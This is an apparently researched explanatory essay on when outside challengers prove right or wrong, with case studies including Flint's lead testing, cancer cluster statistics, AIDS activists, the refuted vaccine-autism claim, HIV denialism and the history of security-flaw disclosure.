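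The missing kits could not have changed the conclusion about the city's water. About 17 percent of the 268 homes, or roughly 45, had water above the limit of 15. Even if every missing or discarded kit had come from a home with clean water, about 15 percent of the 300 would still have been over the limit.

A more serious worry is that the households chose to take part, but the survey probably understated the lead levels that a proper official test would have found. The main influence on lead in the water is the service line, the pipe that connects a house to the water main. The law requires at least half of the samples to come from homes with lead service lines, if the system has enough of them. According to city records, only 32 of the volunteers' homes, or 12 percent, had one. Pieper and colleagues later used those records to draw new samples from the volunteers' results.

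| Sample | 90th percentile for lead (micrograms per litre) |
|---|---|
| City's official test, 2014 | 6 |
| City's official test, 2015 | 11 |
| All 268 volunteers' homes, August 2015 | 26.8 |
| Volunteers' homes, half with lead service lines | 31.7 |
| Volunteers' homes, copper service lines only | 10.7 |

A city could pass or fail a lead test in the same month depending on which houses the samplers visited. City records suggest that only seven of the 69 homes in the official 2015 test had lead service lines, although Flint had told the state that all of them did.

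Documents obtained by the ACLU show how the city's result fell below the limit. On 25 June 2015, with 39 results in and five days left, a state official warned the city that it was over the limit and hoped that the remaining samples would be below it. Seven of the homes in the last batch were on one road where the city had replaced the water main in 2007, and none exceeded 6. The city had also dropped the high reading from the Walters home. The ACLU was a party to the dispute, but the later count of lead pipes supports its main charge. The count does not prove that anyone set out to hide the lead, because poor records and untrained staff also cause utilities to sample the wrong homes.

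### Denial and reversal

Wurfel blamed the survey's results on plumbing in older houses. The Virginia Tech team answered that it had also found very high lead in homes with modern, lead-free plumbing. The Flint Water Advisory Task Force, an independent panel appointed by the governor, later concluded that state agencies had "stubbornly worked to discredit and dismiss" outside warnings, according to Planetizen's *Independent Task Force Blames State Government for Flint Water Poisoning*. The task force's *Final Report* (2016) placed most of the blame for the crisis on the state.

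On 24 September 2015, researchers at Hurley Medical Center, a hospital in Flint, released results of children's blood tests from before and after the switch (State of Michigan, 2020). Their slides, *Pediatric Lead Exposure in Flint, MI*, compare children under five tested from January to mid-September 2013 with those tested in the same months of 2015. Among 1,746 Flint children, the share with at least 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood rose from 2.1 to 4.0 percent. In the two postcodes with high lead in the water, it rose from 2.5 to 6.3 percent. Among 1,670 children elsewhere in the county, whose water had not changed, it rose from 0.6 to 1.0 percent, a difference that chance could easily explain.

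The governor's office changed course in early October, when the two state departments finally acknowledged the problem, according to Michigan Public's *Flint task force report says Gov. Snyder relied on bad information* (2016). Flint returned to Detroit's water on 16 October. The blood results and the water survey came out within weeks of each other, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. But officials could no longer treat lead as a matter for individual householders once tests found it in children's blood across whole neighbourhoods.

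Federal scientists then checked the hospital's finding against a larger set of records. In *Blood Lead Levels Among Children Aged <6 Years*, Kennedy, Yard and colleagues (2016) analysed 9,422 blood tests. The share showing at least 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre rose from 3.1 percent in the year before the switch to river water to 5.0 percent in the first eight months after it. The share then fell to 3.9 percent over the rest of the period on river water and to 1.4 percent after the return to Detroit's supply. After adjustment for age and season, the odds of a high result were 46 percent greater in the first eight months than before the switch (95 percent confidence interval 6 to 101 percent).

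Season may explain part of the final drop, because children's blood lead tends to rise in summer and most of the tests after the return took place in winter. After adjustment for season, the difference between the last period and the first was no longer statistically significant. Families were also still drinking bottled water, which may have lowered the children's blood lead.

### How bad it was, and how good the volunteers' data were

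The volunteers began sampling 16 months after the switch, when lead levels had probably already peaked. Members of the Virginia Tech team wrote in Undark (2020) that lead in the water had risen sharply in the first few months but that levels were "not as bad as first feared". They could study those earlier months because lead that leaves the pipes ends up in sewage, and treatment plants routinely test the solids they remove. *Lead release to potable water during the Flint, Michigan water crisis* (2019) reports a strong correlation between the lead in those solids and the 90th-percentile lead levels in water from five rounds of residents' sampling. The plant collected the sewage data for its own monitoring, so they provide an independent check on the volunteers' work.

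The rise in children's blood lead was also a brief interruption of a long decline. A study of 15,817 blood samples found that 11.8 percent of young children in Flint were above the public action level in 2006 and 3.2 percent in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *A new study finds children's blood lead levels in Flint are declining* (2018). The average rose from 1.19 micrograms per decilitre in 2014 to 1.3 in 2015. The state is still at fault for letting a preventable exposure continue for a year and a half, but describing a whole generation as poisoned goes well beyond the measurements. *Did a Nocebo Effect Contribute to the Rise in Special Education Enrollment* raises the possibility that the expectation of harm itself affected Flint's children after the crisis.

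The residents kept sampling, and in 156 homes that took part in four rounds, the 90th percentile fell from 28.0 in August 2015 to 8.4 in November 2016. A fifth round in August 2017 gave 7.9, close to the state's figures of 7 and 6 from that year. By then the state was sampling the right homes. Officials had criticised the team for its first results, and activists now attacked it for reporting that the water was getting better. The team's method is more credible because its results did not always support the people who used it.

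In Flint, volunteers collected the water samples and professionals analyzed them. In Safecast, a project that began in Japan after the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011, volunteers take the measurements themselves, using Geiger counters that record each reading with its location. The project publishes the data for anyone to reuse. Calibration is a bigger concern when volunteers take the measurements. A Geiger counter registers pulses, and converting them into a radiation dose requires an assumption about which radioactive substance produced them. If all the counters have the same error, the data can still show that one street has more radiation than another, but may be wrong about whether either street exceeds an official limit.

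### The record on suspected cancer clusters

Health agencies' records on suspected cancer clusters are a better guide than Flint to how often worried residents are right, because they include investigations that found nothing. The CDC, the main US public health agency, defines a cancer cluster in its guidance *Cancer Characteristics, Definitions, and Recent Investigations* as more cases than expected of the same or related cancers among a group of people in one area over a set period.

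Goodman, Naiman and colleagues (2012), in *Cancer clusters in the USA*, collected every public report they could find of American investigations between 1990 and 2011 that began because a community suspected a cancer cluster. They found 428 investigations, which covered 567 cancers or groups of cancers. The investigators confirmed an increase for 72 of the 567, or 13 percent. They linked three of these to a suspected exposure, with varying certainty, and identified a clear cause for one. The National Cancer Institute's *Cancer Clusters* gives the total as 576 investigations, which appears to be a mistaken reference to the 567 cancers.

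The 13 percent is a confirmed rate, which software companies can also calculate for reports of security flaws. To count as confirmed, an increase generally had to be statistically significant for the cancer and the group of people that the community had named at the start. If the community had been worried about all cancers, a raised rate of one cancer among elderly men did not count. In Texas, however, the reviewers counted any cluster that the state thought worth pursuing.

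Investigators found a clear cause only around Charleston, South Carolina, where the rate of cancer of the pleura, the lining of the lungs, was four times what they expected. Twelve of the 19 patients had worked at the naval shipyard. Doctors already knew that asbestos caused this cancer in shipyard workers, so the most successful investigation in two decades did not identify a new cause of cancer.

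Goodman and colleagues' exclusions affect these numbers in both directions. They left out clusters among people with the same job, which have a much better record of revealing causes. They also left out infectious diseases, investigations that began with a known chemical spill or factory and no prior suspicion of raised cancer rates, and inquiries that never led to a formal investigation. Agencies may receive 1,000 to 2,000 inquiries a year about suspected disease clusters, and they settle most of them in the first phone call. The 428 investigations had already passed this screening, so the confirmed rate for all inquiries is probably well below 13 percent.

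Earlier reviews were just as discouraging. CDC investigated 108 community clusters between 1961 and 1982 and did not establish a cause for any of them. In 1990, Minnesota reported on more than 500 investigations. Only one, in a workplace, had an important result for public health.

Failing to find a cause does not prove there is none. A study in a small town can easily miss a real effect because there are few cases. CDC's review of studies published from 2010 to 2020 found several with statistically significant links between cancer and an environmental exposure. But most of these began with a suspected exposure, and many relied on how far people lived from a site instead of measuring their exposure. These studies justify further research but do not overturn the older record.

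### Why clusters mislead

Chance alone produces many clusters. Suppose that 1,000 towns have the same underlying risk of one cancer, and an epidemiologist tests each town for an excess at the 5 percent level, which means accepting a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in each. The expected number of false alarms is 1,000 × 0.05 = 50. Residents of those 50 towns will have seen a real excess of cases, but they will be wrong if they attribute it to a local hazard.

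Checking for clusters of 20 unrelated cancers raises the expected number of false alarms to 1,000, and the chance that any given town has at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Goodman and colleagues cite an analysis of 85 cancers in Minnesota's counties that found 100,000 apparent clusters. About 10,000 had rates at least twice the state's, and 1,500 were statistically significant.

Even if a few of the towns had real hazards, most flagged towns would not. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 towns have a dangerous exposure and the test for one cancer detects eight of them. The test will also flag about 50 of the other 990, so someone in a flagged town has roughly a one in seven chance of living near a real hazard.

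Residents also tend to draw the boundary after they have seen the cases. Suppose a town of 5,000 people has five cases of a cancer, exactly the expected number. If three of the patients live in a neighbourhood of 500, where the expected number is 0.5, the neighbourhood has six times the normal rate. Epidemiologists compare this to a Texan who fires at a barn and then paints the target around the bullet hole. A significance test on those three cases does not help, because they are the reason anyone chose the neighbourhood. A fairer test would fix the boundary now and count new cases in later years.

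Another difficulty is that most adult cancers take decades to develop, as Goodman, LaKind and colleagues explain in *Cancer Cluster Investigations*. Some of the people who drank from a contaminated well will have moved away before they fall ill, and some of the patients living nearby will have arrived recently. Cancer registries routinely record a patient's current address but usually not earlier ones. Childhood cancers avoid much of this problem because the delay cannot be longer than the child's life, but they are rare, so there are few cases to study.

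### Woburn

The case of Woburn, Massachusetts, is less clear than Flint or the false alarms. Residents noticed an unusual number of children with leukaemia and suspected the water. The state health department confirmed that the rate was high, though only among boys. Two of the town's wells were contaminated, but whether the water caused the leukaemia is still disputed. The bestselling book *A Civil Action* is about the case.

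The state's first investigation found no significant difference in exposure between the sick children and healthy children chosen for comparison. Goodman and colleagues describe a later case-control study of exposure to water from the two wells during different periods before and after birth. For exposure during pregnancy, the odds ratio was 8.33, meaning the odds of exposure were about eight times as high for the children with leukaemia as for the others. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.73 to 94.67. An odds ratio of 1 means no association, so the data were compatible with no effect, a slight protective effect or a very large increase in risk. An interval this wide usually means that at least one of the groups included only a few children.

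One result was statistically significant. Children's risk of leukaemia rose across three groups of mothers, those with no exposure, less exposure and more exposure during pregnancy, as one would expect if the water was to blame. But the study examined four periods, and four independent tests at the 5 percent level would produce at least one false positive about 19 percent of the time if the water had no effect. The periods overlapped, so the true figure is probably lower, but the result is still weaker evidence than if the researchers had tested pregnancy alone. Exposure between birth and diagnosis showed no association with leukaemia.

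Investigators studying a cluster in Dover Township, New Jersey, also found an association between leukaemia and exposure before birth, but only in girls, whereas the excess in Woburn was in boys. Nobody has confirmed either result elsewhere. The residents of Woburn were right about the cluster and the wells, and they may well have been right about the connection between them, but the town had too few cases to settle the question.

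### Measuring an exposure and inferring a cause

Flint's residents had an easier claim to prove. They had to show that lead in the water exceeded the level set in a federal rule. They did not have to show that it had hurt anyone, because scientists had long since established that lead harms children. A sceptic could repeat the test with new water samples.

Lead in the tap water was easier to establish than its effects on residents. Blood tests showed that more children had absorbed lead, and the researchers could compare the same months before and after a known date, with the surrounding county as a control. Kennedy and colleagues still warned that they had not measured other sources of lead, such as old paint, and that few infants had been tested. It would be harder still to link a particular child's difficulties at school to the water. People investigating a cancer cluster face a similar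 problem, because they have to start from the illness and often don't know which substance to look for. In Goodman and colleagues' review, communities named anything from power lines to golf courses, and the reports listed no exposure for half of the suspected brain cancer clusters.

More money would not necessarily help, since states that investigated more deeply were no more likely to reach a definite conclusion than states that produced a few reports. Goodman and colleagues instead recommend starting from a specific cancer and a measurable chemical, such as a named group of solvents, rather than the "groundwater contamination" a community might describe.

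Health agencies still have reasons to respond to communities' reports of cancer. Goodman, LaKind and colleagues point out that such a report can reveal a problem worth fixing even if that problem is unrelated to the cancers. A contaminated well, for example, is dangerous enough to close whether or not anyone can connect it to a particular child's illness.

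## Case histories: patients and parents who challenged medicine

Researchers cannot test a drug without patients, which gives outsiders more influence in medicine than in most technical fields. American AIDS activists used this influence in the 1980s and 1990s to change how researchers ran drug trials. Like the activists, parents who believed that vaccines had caused their children's autism had a personal stake, distrusted officials and attracted press coverage, but large studies have contradicted their claim. A third campaign, led by an eminent virologist, denied that HIV causes AIDS and helped keep effective drugs from patients in South Africa.

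### How AIDS activists learned the science

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses American medicines, approved the first AIDS drug, AZT, in early 1987. According to *AIDS and Objectivity*, in Issues in Science and Technology, AZT helped start a series of conflicts that transformed the agency. In *The Construction of Lay Expertise*, the sociologist Steven Epstein (1995) drew on interviews with activists, researchers and officials to explain how people without scientific training won a say in AIDS research.

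In the mid-1980s activists mainly attacked the FDA for approving drugs too slowly, and some ran "buyers clubs" that imported unproven treatments. They later realised that faster approval would achieve little while there were few drugs to approve, so they turned to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which ran the publicly funded trials. More than 1,000 people demonstrated at the FDA in 1988, and another large crowd demonstrated at the NIH in 1990. The protests made officials pay attention, but activists could not use them to argue about the details of a trial.

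Some activists therefore taught themselves the science. Mark Harrington had studied German art and film at Harvard and was writing film scripts when he discovered ACT UP, the best-known protest group. He stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a 50-page glossary for other members. Brenda Lein, an activist in San Francisco, took home a foot-high stack of papers on one drug and had to read it about ten times before it made sense. Activists often began with the rules of a single trial and worked back to the biology.

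The best of the activists had clearly acquired interactional expertise, and scientists noticed the difference. The virologist Douglas Richman recalled that he would have punished a medical student for the errors in Harrington's first talk to the researchers, but that Harrington became a "very sophisticated important contributor". Anthony Fauci, who directed the NIH's institute for infectious diseases, thought some activists had no idea what they were talking about and others were more brilliant than some of the scientists.

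Few other patient groups could have done the same. The leading AIDS activists were mostly white, middle-class, well-educated men. Gay communities in American cities already had political organisations, could raise money, and included doctors and scientists who could teach the others. People with HIV also often go years before developing symptoms, which gave many of them time to campaign.

### What gave the activists a hearing

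Activists persuaded officials that they spoke for the people in the trials. Researchers needed volunteers to enrol and follow the rules, and activists could influence whether they did. But Epstein points out that activists, people with HIV and trial participants were only partly overlapping groups. It was never certain that the activists represented the others. Michelle Roland, a former activist, told him that she had represented only activists.

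They also combined ethical arguments with scientific ones. Early trials enrolled mostly middle-class white men, and activists argued that women, ethnic minorities, drug users and people with haemophilia had a right to experimental treatments too. Even researchers who rejected that argument had to answer the scientific one, that a trial should include the kinds of people who will eventually take the drug because its results may not otherwise apply to them.

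The activists' most effective move was to take sides in an existing dispute among researchers. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein, a Yale professor and an authority on clinical trials, had distinguished "fastidious" trials, which use similar patients and strict rules to get a clean answer, from "pragmatic" trials, which accept the variety of ordinary patients to learn what works in practice. John James, a former computer programmer who edited the newsletter AIDS Treatment News, learned of the distinction from a book on research ethics and passed it on to his readers.

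Activists argued that the strict rules were self-defeating. Many trials excluded people who had taken other drugs, so some patients lied to get in, and others secretly took extra medicines during the trial. Terry Sutton, who feared going blind from a viral infection, could not join a trial because he had already tried another drug for the infection. His roommate was putting off treatment to stay eligible.

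This should have worried researchers, because a drug's effect is harder to detect when patients in the untreated group secretly take it. Suppose a drug cuts the death rate during a trial from 20 to 10 percent. If 30 percent of the untreated group secretly obtain the drug, that group's death rate falls to 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 10 = 17 percent. The difference between the groups shrinks from 10 percentage points to 7, and researchers need nearly twice as many patients to detect it. Loosening a trial's rules can therefore make its results clearer if patients are then willing to follow them.

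### What changed, and what it cost

Researchers widened the entry criteria for trials, enrolled more varied patients and let participants take other medicines. Activists became voting members of the NIH committees that oversaw AIDS drug research, and patients' representatives joined the FDA meetings on new drugs. Officials broadened the definition of AIDS to include conditions that affect women with HIV.

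Access to drugs also changed in 1992. The FDA adopted accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious illness on early evidence, such as an improved blood test, while it completes further trials. The government also set up a "parallel track" to give experimental AIDS drugs to patients who could not join a trial.

The activists deserve only part of the credit for the changes in trial design. Many of these changes were already normal in cancer research, as Epstein notes, and statisticians who had moved from cancer to AIDS knew this. Epstein is not a neutral observer. In his book on the same subject, *Impure Science* (1996), he acknowledges "strong sympathies" for the activists, though he says he does not want to cheer them on.

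His 1995 article appeared before combination treatments made HIV a manageable illness, so it can show that practice changed but not that the changes saved lives. Faster approval could have helped or harmed patients, because it brings good drugs to them sooner but also lets more useless ones through.

Success also divided the movement into "lay expert" activists, who sat on committees, and "lay lay" activists, who did not. Some activists accused the lay experts of losing touch with the people they claimed to represent, and others resented white men's better access to officials. These tensions contributed to formal splits in several cities.

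As hopes of a quick cure faded and the benefits of existing drugs came into dispute, several leading activists came to favour something closer to the strict trials they had once attacked. Critics in the movement thought the prestige of science had seduced them. Epstein found little or no sign that officials had co-opted the activists in any fundamental way. The activists also had good reason to want reliable answers, since many of them would be taking the drugs.

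### Vaccines and autism

The modern claim that vaccines cause autism began with a doctor. In February 1998 The Lancet, a leading medical journal, published a paper by Andrew Wakefield of the Royal Free Hospital in London and 12 colleagues. They described 12 children with developmental disorders and bowel problems. In eight cases, the child's parents or doctor linked the start of behavioural symptoms to MMR, the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. Wakefield and his colleagues had no comparison group and acknowledged that they had not proved a link, but at a press conference he recommended giving the three vaccines separately.

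Many parents believed the claim because it matched what they had seen. Children usually have their first MMR dose soon after their first birthday, and parents often first notice signs of autism around the same age. Suppose that the parents of 12,000 autistic children first notice signs during the child's second year, spread evenly over the 12 months. If every child has the vaccine at 13 months, about 1,000 families will notice the first signs in the month after it, even if the vaccine has no effect. These parents would remember the order of events correctly, but like residents who suspect a cancer cluster, they could not tell from their own experience what had caused the autism.

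Denmark was a good place to test Wakefield's theory because it keeps national records of both vaccinations and diagnoses. Madsen and colleagues (2002) followed 537,303 children born there from 1991 to 1998. The risk of autism among vaccinated children was 0.92 times the risk among the others, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.68 to 1.24. This result did not support the theory, but it was compatible with an increase in risk of up to 24 percent.

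Hviid and colleagues (2019) then followed 657,461 Danish children born from 1999 to 2010, about 5 percent of whom never had MMR. The vaccinated children had 0.93 times the risk of autism, with a confidence interval of 0.85 to 1.02. Parents who already have an autistic child may avoid the vaccine for later children, which would raise the autism rate among the unvaccinated and could hide a real effect. Hviid and colleagues looked separately at children with autistic siblings and found no increased risk with vaccination among them either.

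The Danish studies are part of a much larger body of evidence. The president of the American Academy of Pediatrics said in Michigan Public's *The CDC revives debunked 'link' between childhood vaccines and autism* (2025) that more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998, covering over 5.6 million people in seven countries, had shown no link.

Another outsider, the journalist Brian Deer, did much to discredit the original paper. He reported in 2004 that Wakefield had received money from a lawyer who was preparing to sue vaccine manufacturers. Most of the co-authors withdrew the paper's interpretation that year. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, later found Wakefield guilty of dishonesty and of subjecting children to unjustified procedures. The Lancet retracted the paper in February 2010, and the council struck Wakefield off the medical register a few months later.

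Readers of the paper could not have discovered this, because they could not see the children's medical records or Wakefield's payments. But they could have seen that 12 selected cases were very weak evidence. Researchers could test the claim about vaccines without knowing about Wakefield's conduct, and the first large Danish study came out more than seven years before the retraction.

The campaign continued after the retraction and the studies, partly because campaigners changed their claim. Many shifted the blame from MMR to thimerosal, a preservative containing mercury that MMR had never contained. American manufacturers had removed it from nearly all routine childhood vaccines by 2001, but autism diagnoses kept rising. Others then blamed aluminium in vaccines, or the total number of injections. Changing an explanation is reasonable if the evidence points to the new one, but these campaigners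 kept the conclusion that vaccines cause autism and replaced the explanation each time it failed.

### How a refuted claim gained official backing

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a lawyer who had chaired an anti-vaccine group, became the US health secretary in 2025. To win confirmation, he promised Senator Bill Cassidy, a doctor, that he would not remove the CDC website's statements rejecting a link between vaccines and autism. In November 2025 the CDC kept the heading "Vaccines do not cause autism", with a footnote attributing this to the agreement with Cassidy, according to Bloomberg Law's *CDC Breaks from Medical Consensus on Vaccine-Autism Link*.

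Below the heading, the agency now called the same statement "not an evidence-based claim". Its reason was that studies "have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism" (HealthDay, 2025). The CDC changed the page again in July 2026, and Cassidy then agreed to support the nominee for CDC director. Funk (2026) reported in *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement* that the revised page still described the statement as not evidence-based.

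No study could meet the standard the CDC set. Researchers can only narrow the range of possible effects, and for MMR that range is now very narrow. About 1 percent of the children in the 2019 Danish study had an autism diagnosis. The top of the confidence interval, a 2 percent increase in risk, would mean about two extra diagnoses for every 10,000 children. That limit still allows for a small group of unusually sensitive children, but MMR could not explain a large rise in autism.

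The CDC's wording covers other childhood vaccines besides MMR. Andersson and colleagues (2025) studied aluminium in early childhood vaccines, using records of 1.2 million Danish children, and found no increase in autism among children who had received more of it.

President Donald Trump went further on 10 August 2026, when he signed an executive order calling for fewer childhood vaccines and for splitting MMR into three injections, as Wakefield had recommended 28 years earlier. The order does not mention autism, but Trump publicly blamed vaccines for the rise in cases (Seitz and Armour, 2026, *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls*). The order came with no new scientific evidence (Alvarado, 2026, *Trump signs order seeking to upend childhood vaccine schedule*). Kennedy had promised to identify the causes of autism, but his research project had missed its deadline and produced no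 evidence against vaccines.

The order probably has little direct legal force. Mosbergen explains in *What Trump's Executive Order Could Mean for Childhood Vaccines* (2026) that the CDC sets the national schedule after taking advice from an expert committee. In January 2026 the agency had tried to cut the number of routinely recommended vaccines from 17 to 11 without consulting the committee, and a federal judge blocked the change in March. The judge objected to the procedure, so the ruling might not stop an administration that followed the rules. States are also increasingly setting their own policies, according to KFF's *The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026).

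Official support can still do harm without changing the law. The paediatrician Paul Offit told Mosbergen that the order would cause "confusion and chaos", and measles cases in the United States were already at a 35-year high. Kennedy has not distanced himself from the campaign. In September 2026 he gave the keynote address at a conference of his former group (PBS News, *RFK Jr. speaks at conference for anti-vaccine group he founded*, 2026). In it he praised Wakefield for "courageously" raising questions, according to *RFK Jr.'s Secretive Autism Crusade Endangers People With Autism* (2026), an opinion piece by Defend Public Health, a group that opposes his policies.

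AIDS activists also gained positions inside government, but they sat on NIH committees, where they had to persuade the scientists beside them. Kennedy, by contrast, runs the department that employs many of the scientists who would normally check his claims.

### Denying that HIV causes AIDS

Peter Duesberg had better scientific credentials than Wakefield or any of the leading AIDS activists. He was a virologist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a member of the National Academy of Sciences, and he had done important early work on genes that cause cancer. From 1987 he argued that HIV was harmless, and he later blamed AIDS on recreational drugs and AZT.

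British patients with haemophilia provided a good test of Duesberg's theory because some had caught HIV from contaminated clotting products, while others had the same disease and similar treatment but no HIV. Among patients with severe haemophilia, Darby and colleagues (1995) found that about 8 in 1,000 of those without the virus died each year, the same rate as before the epidemic. Among those with the virus, the rate had risen to 81 in 1,000 by 1991–92. The theory could not easily explain a tenfold difference between such similar groups, but Duesberg did not give it up.

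Duesberg's theory did the most damage after President Thabo Mbeki of South Africa took it seriously. In 2000 Mbeki invited Duesberg, a member of the National Academy of Sciences, and other deniers onto an advisory panel, and his government delayed the use of HIV drugs in public hospitals. Many people died without treatment that was already keeping patients alive elsewhere. The Treatment Action Campaign, a group led by people with HIV and their supporters, rightly opposed the government and took it to court. In 2002 the Constitutional Court ordered the government to widen access to a drug used to prevent mothers from passing HIV to their babies.

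### Telling the campaigns apart

Credentials were a poor guide to who was right in these cases, but the balance of opinion among specialists was a better one. Researchers already disagreed about strict and pragmatic trials when the activists joined in, so the activists had expert allies from the start. Very few virologists agreed with Duesberg, and specialists' support for Wakefield's theory shrank as the studies came in. Anyone could have observed this difference at the time. But the same test would have counted against Hugh DeHaven in the 1930s, when hardly any specialists shared his interest in how people survive crashes.

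The outsiders who succeeded were also more willing to drop a refuted claim. In 1988 leading AIDS activists wrote that giving a placebo to any group of seriously ill patients was unethical. By the mid-1990s nearly all treatment activists accepted placebos where no effective treatment existed, and many called their earlier position naive, according to Epstein. Neither Duesberg nor the leaders of the vaccine campaign ever made a comparable change.

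This evidence is weaker than it looks. The dispute over placebos was partly ethical, so no trial could have refuted the activists' first position outright. The activists could also give it up more easily because they had already won larger changes, whereas Wakefield and Duesberg had each staked their reputation on a single claim.

Activists also differed in how they responded to evidence. ACT UP's San Francisco chapter split in 1990, and many of its treatment activists left to form a separate group. In the following years, the original chapter came to deny that HIV causes AIDS. Both groups came from the same movement and had the same reasons to distrust officials, so the movement's character cannot explain why only one group kept learning.

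This test is also difficult to use in advance. Nobody in 1988 could have known that the activists would change their minds about placebos. Someone who has not changed their mind may be stubborn, or may not have seen any good evidence against their claim. People may also change their minds because they are giving in to pressure, as critics suspected of the activists.

A more practical test is whether people state beforehand what result would change their minds and let others see how they will look for it. Kennedy's search for the causes of autism does badly on openness. Helen Tager-Flusberg, a psychologist who runs the Coalition of Autism Scientists, told Seitz and Armour that the search was "as opaque as it could possibly be". The CDC's wording does badly on stating what result would change minds, since no study can rule out every possible effect.

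## Case histories: independent security researchers

A security researcher can often convince a sceptic by making a product fail in front of them. Residents who suspect a cancer cluster and parents who blame a vaccine have no comparable way to prove their case. Security researchers also have easier access to what they study, because anyone who buys a lock, a phone or a car owns a complete working example and can examine it for months. The field has therefore come to depend on outsiders, and many companies pay them. Bug bounties are standing offers to pay outsiders who report valid flaws. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2023) traces them to the browser maker Netscape in 1995. Google, Apple and the US Department of Defense now run them too.

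Many of these outsiders are security professionals who don't work for the company whose product they test. They can still help its designers, who have to close every gap because any one of them could let an intruder in.

A demonstration proves that a flaw exists, but not that criminals are likely to use it. Publishing the demonstration may also teach them how.

### The lock-picking dispute of 1851

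People argued about whether to publish security flaws long before computers existed. In 1851 Alfred Hobbs, who represented an American lock company at London's Great Exhibition, picked two British locks that were supposed to be unpickable. He opened Chubb's "detector" lock within half an hour. The Bramah lock had stood for decades in its maker's shop window, beside an offer of 200 guineas to anyone who could make a tool to pick it. Hobbs took 51 hours, spread over 16 days, to open it (Churchill, 2015, *The spectacle of security*).

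The Times worried that a taste for lock-picking would spread to the wrong people, and some journalists left Hobbs's methods out of their reports. Hobbs and Dodd replied in *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853) with an argument that security researchers still use. Rogues "already know much more than we can teach them", they wrote, and will be the first to exploit a weak lock, so honest owners ought to hear about it too. Hobbs had a commercial interest in the question because he sold a rival lock.

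The fears of 1851 did not come true. George Price, a safe maker, searched for a case in which a thief had picked a good modern lock and could not find one. A decade later he examined 36 recent safe-breakings and found two that involved lock-picking. But this evidence also casts doubt on how much good the publicity did, because burglars were using crowbars, drills and copied keys while lock makers were patenting defences against Hobbs's technique. In 1865 a gang robbed a jeweller in Cornhill, London, by hammering wedges into the frame of the safe and wrenching the door open. Churchill suggests that the contests had led manufacturers to concentrate on locks and neglect the safes.

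The contests were also less conclusive than they looked. When Chubb's foreman picked one of Hobbs's locks in 1854, newspapers celebrated a British victory. Hobbs pointed out that it was a cheap model for drawers and tills, and that he had already admitted its fault in public. Bramah's firm objected that no burglar would ever get 16 days alone with a lock.

### From full publication to deadlines

Software researchers had the same argument in the 1990s. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which opened at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988, collected reports of flaws and passed them to software makers. Many researchers complained that the makers then did nothing for months. From 1993, researchers could publish every detail on Bugtraq, a mailing list that anyone could read, including criminals and the makers' customers.

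Supporters of full publication argued that companies repair flaws only when customers are angry, and that users cannot protect themselves from a danger they do not know about. Opponents replied that most criminals are not skilled enough to discover a flaw but can follow instructions. In 2001 Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, called publishing ready-made attacks "information anarchy".

Most researchers now practise coordinated disclosure, which means telling the software's maker about a flaw first and publishing it after a fix or a deadline. CERT/CC adopted a 45-day deadline in 2000, and Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, began with a 90-day deadline in 2014. Without a deadline, a maker could keep a flaw secret indefinitely by never fixing it.

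### Does publicity speed up repairs?

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, tested whether vendors patch a flaw faster once it is public. Using records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq, they estimated that disclosure made vendors 137 percent more likely to patch and that immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days.

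The 137 percent is best read as a change in the pace of repair. If makers fixed 4 out of every 100 outstanding secret flaws in a given week, they would fix 9 or 10 out of every 100 public ones. Makers also patched severe flaws sooner, and open-source projects were faster than companies that kept their code private. Makers responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not handled. Arora and colleagues suggest that CERT/CC communicated better with the companies and gave them useful analysis of each flaw.

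The study was observational, because nobody chose at random which flaws became public. People who publish immediately may favour flaws that are easy to fix, which would exaggerate the effect, or companies that are slow to respond, which would hide it. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog that re-plotted the data for 2001 to 2003, contrasted the curve with the "popular belief" that publicity hurries companies up. The curve does not adjust for how severe the flaws were or who made the software, so it does not refute the study, but it is a reason not to rely on the exact figures. The data also come from a time when far fewer programs updated automatically.

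Even if the estimate is right, it does not show that immediate publication makes users safer. Suppose a maker would take 60 days to fix a secret flaw and 31 days to fix a public one. Immediate publication would expose users for 31 days to a flaw that every criminal knows about, instead of for 60 days to one that perhaps a few know about. It reduces the total risk only if each day is more than about half (31/60) as dangerous when the flaw is secret as when it is public. That seems unlikely for most flaws, though it could be true of one that criminals were already exploiting.

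A disclosure deadline can press a software maker to fix a flaw without making the flaw public immediately. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora and two colleagues modelled an authority that sets the deadline and a maker that decides when to patch. The maker usually prefers to patch later than would be best for everyone, because its customers suffer much of the damage from attacks. The authority can correct this by shortening the deadline.

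### The Jeep recall

Charlie Miller, a security engineer at Twitter, and Chris Valasek, who worked for the security firm IOActive, were both outside the car industry. In 2013 they plugged a laptop into a Toyota Prius and a Ford Escape and showed that they could interfere with the steering and brakes. Carmakers were unimpressed because an attacker would have to be inside the car. Miller told Scientific American that the manufacturers "blew us off", so the two decided to attack a car remotely (*Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*).

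In July 2015 *Wired* described how security researchers had taken control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet while a reporter for the magazine was driving it. They could change the car's speed and operate its brakes, radio and windscreen wipers (Krisher, 2015, *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4M vehicles to prevent hacking*). They had first told Fiat Chrysler about their research the previous October.

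FCA US (2015), Fiat Chrysler's American arm, told the regulator that a firm it had hired to test its security had already found the weakness in January 2014. The supplier began building the main repairs into new cars that July, while people who already owned an affected car waited another year for a software update. Miller and Valasek therefore added little to what the company knew about the danger, but they made it act on behalf of existing owners.

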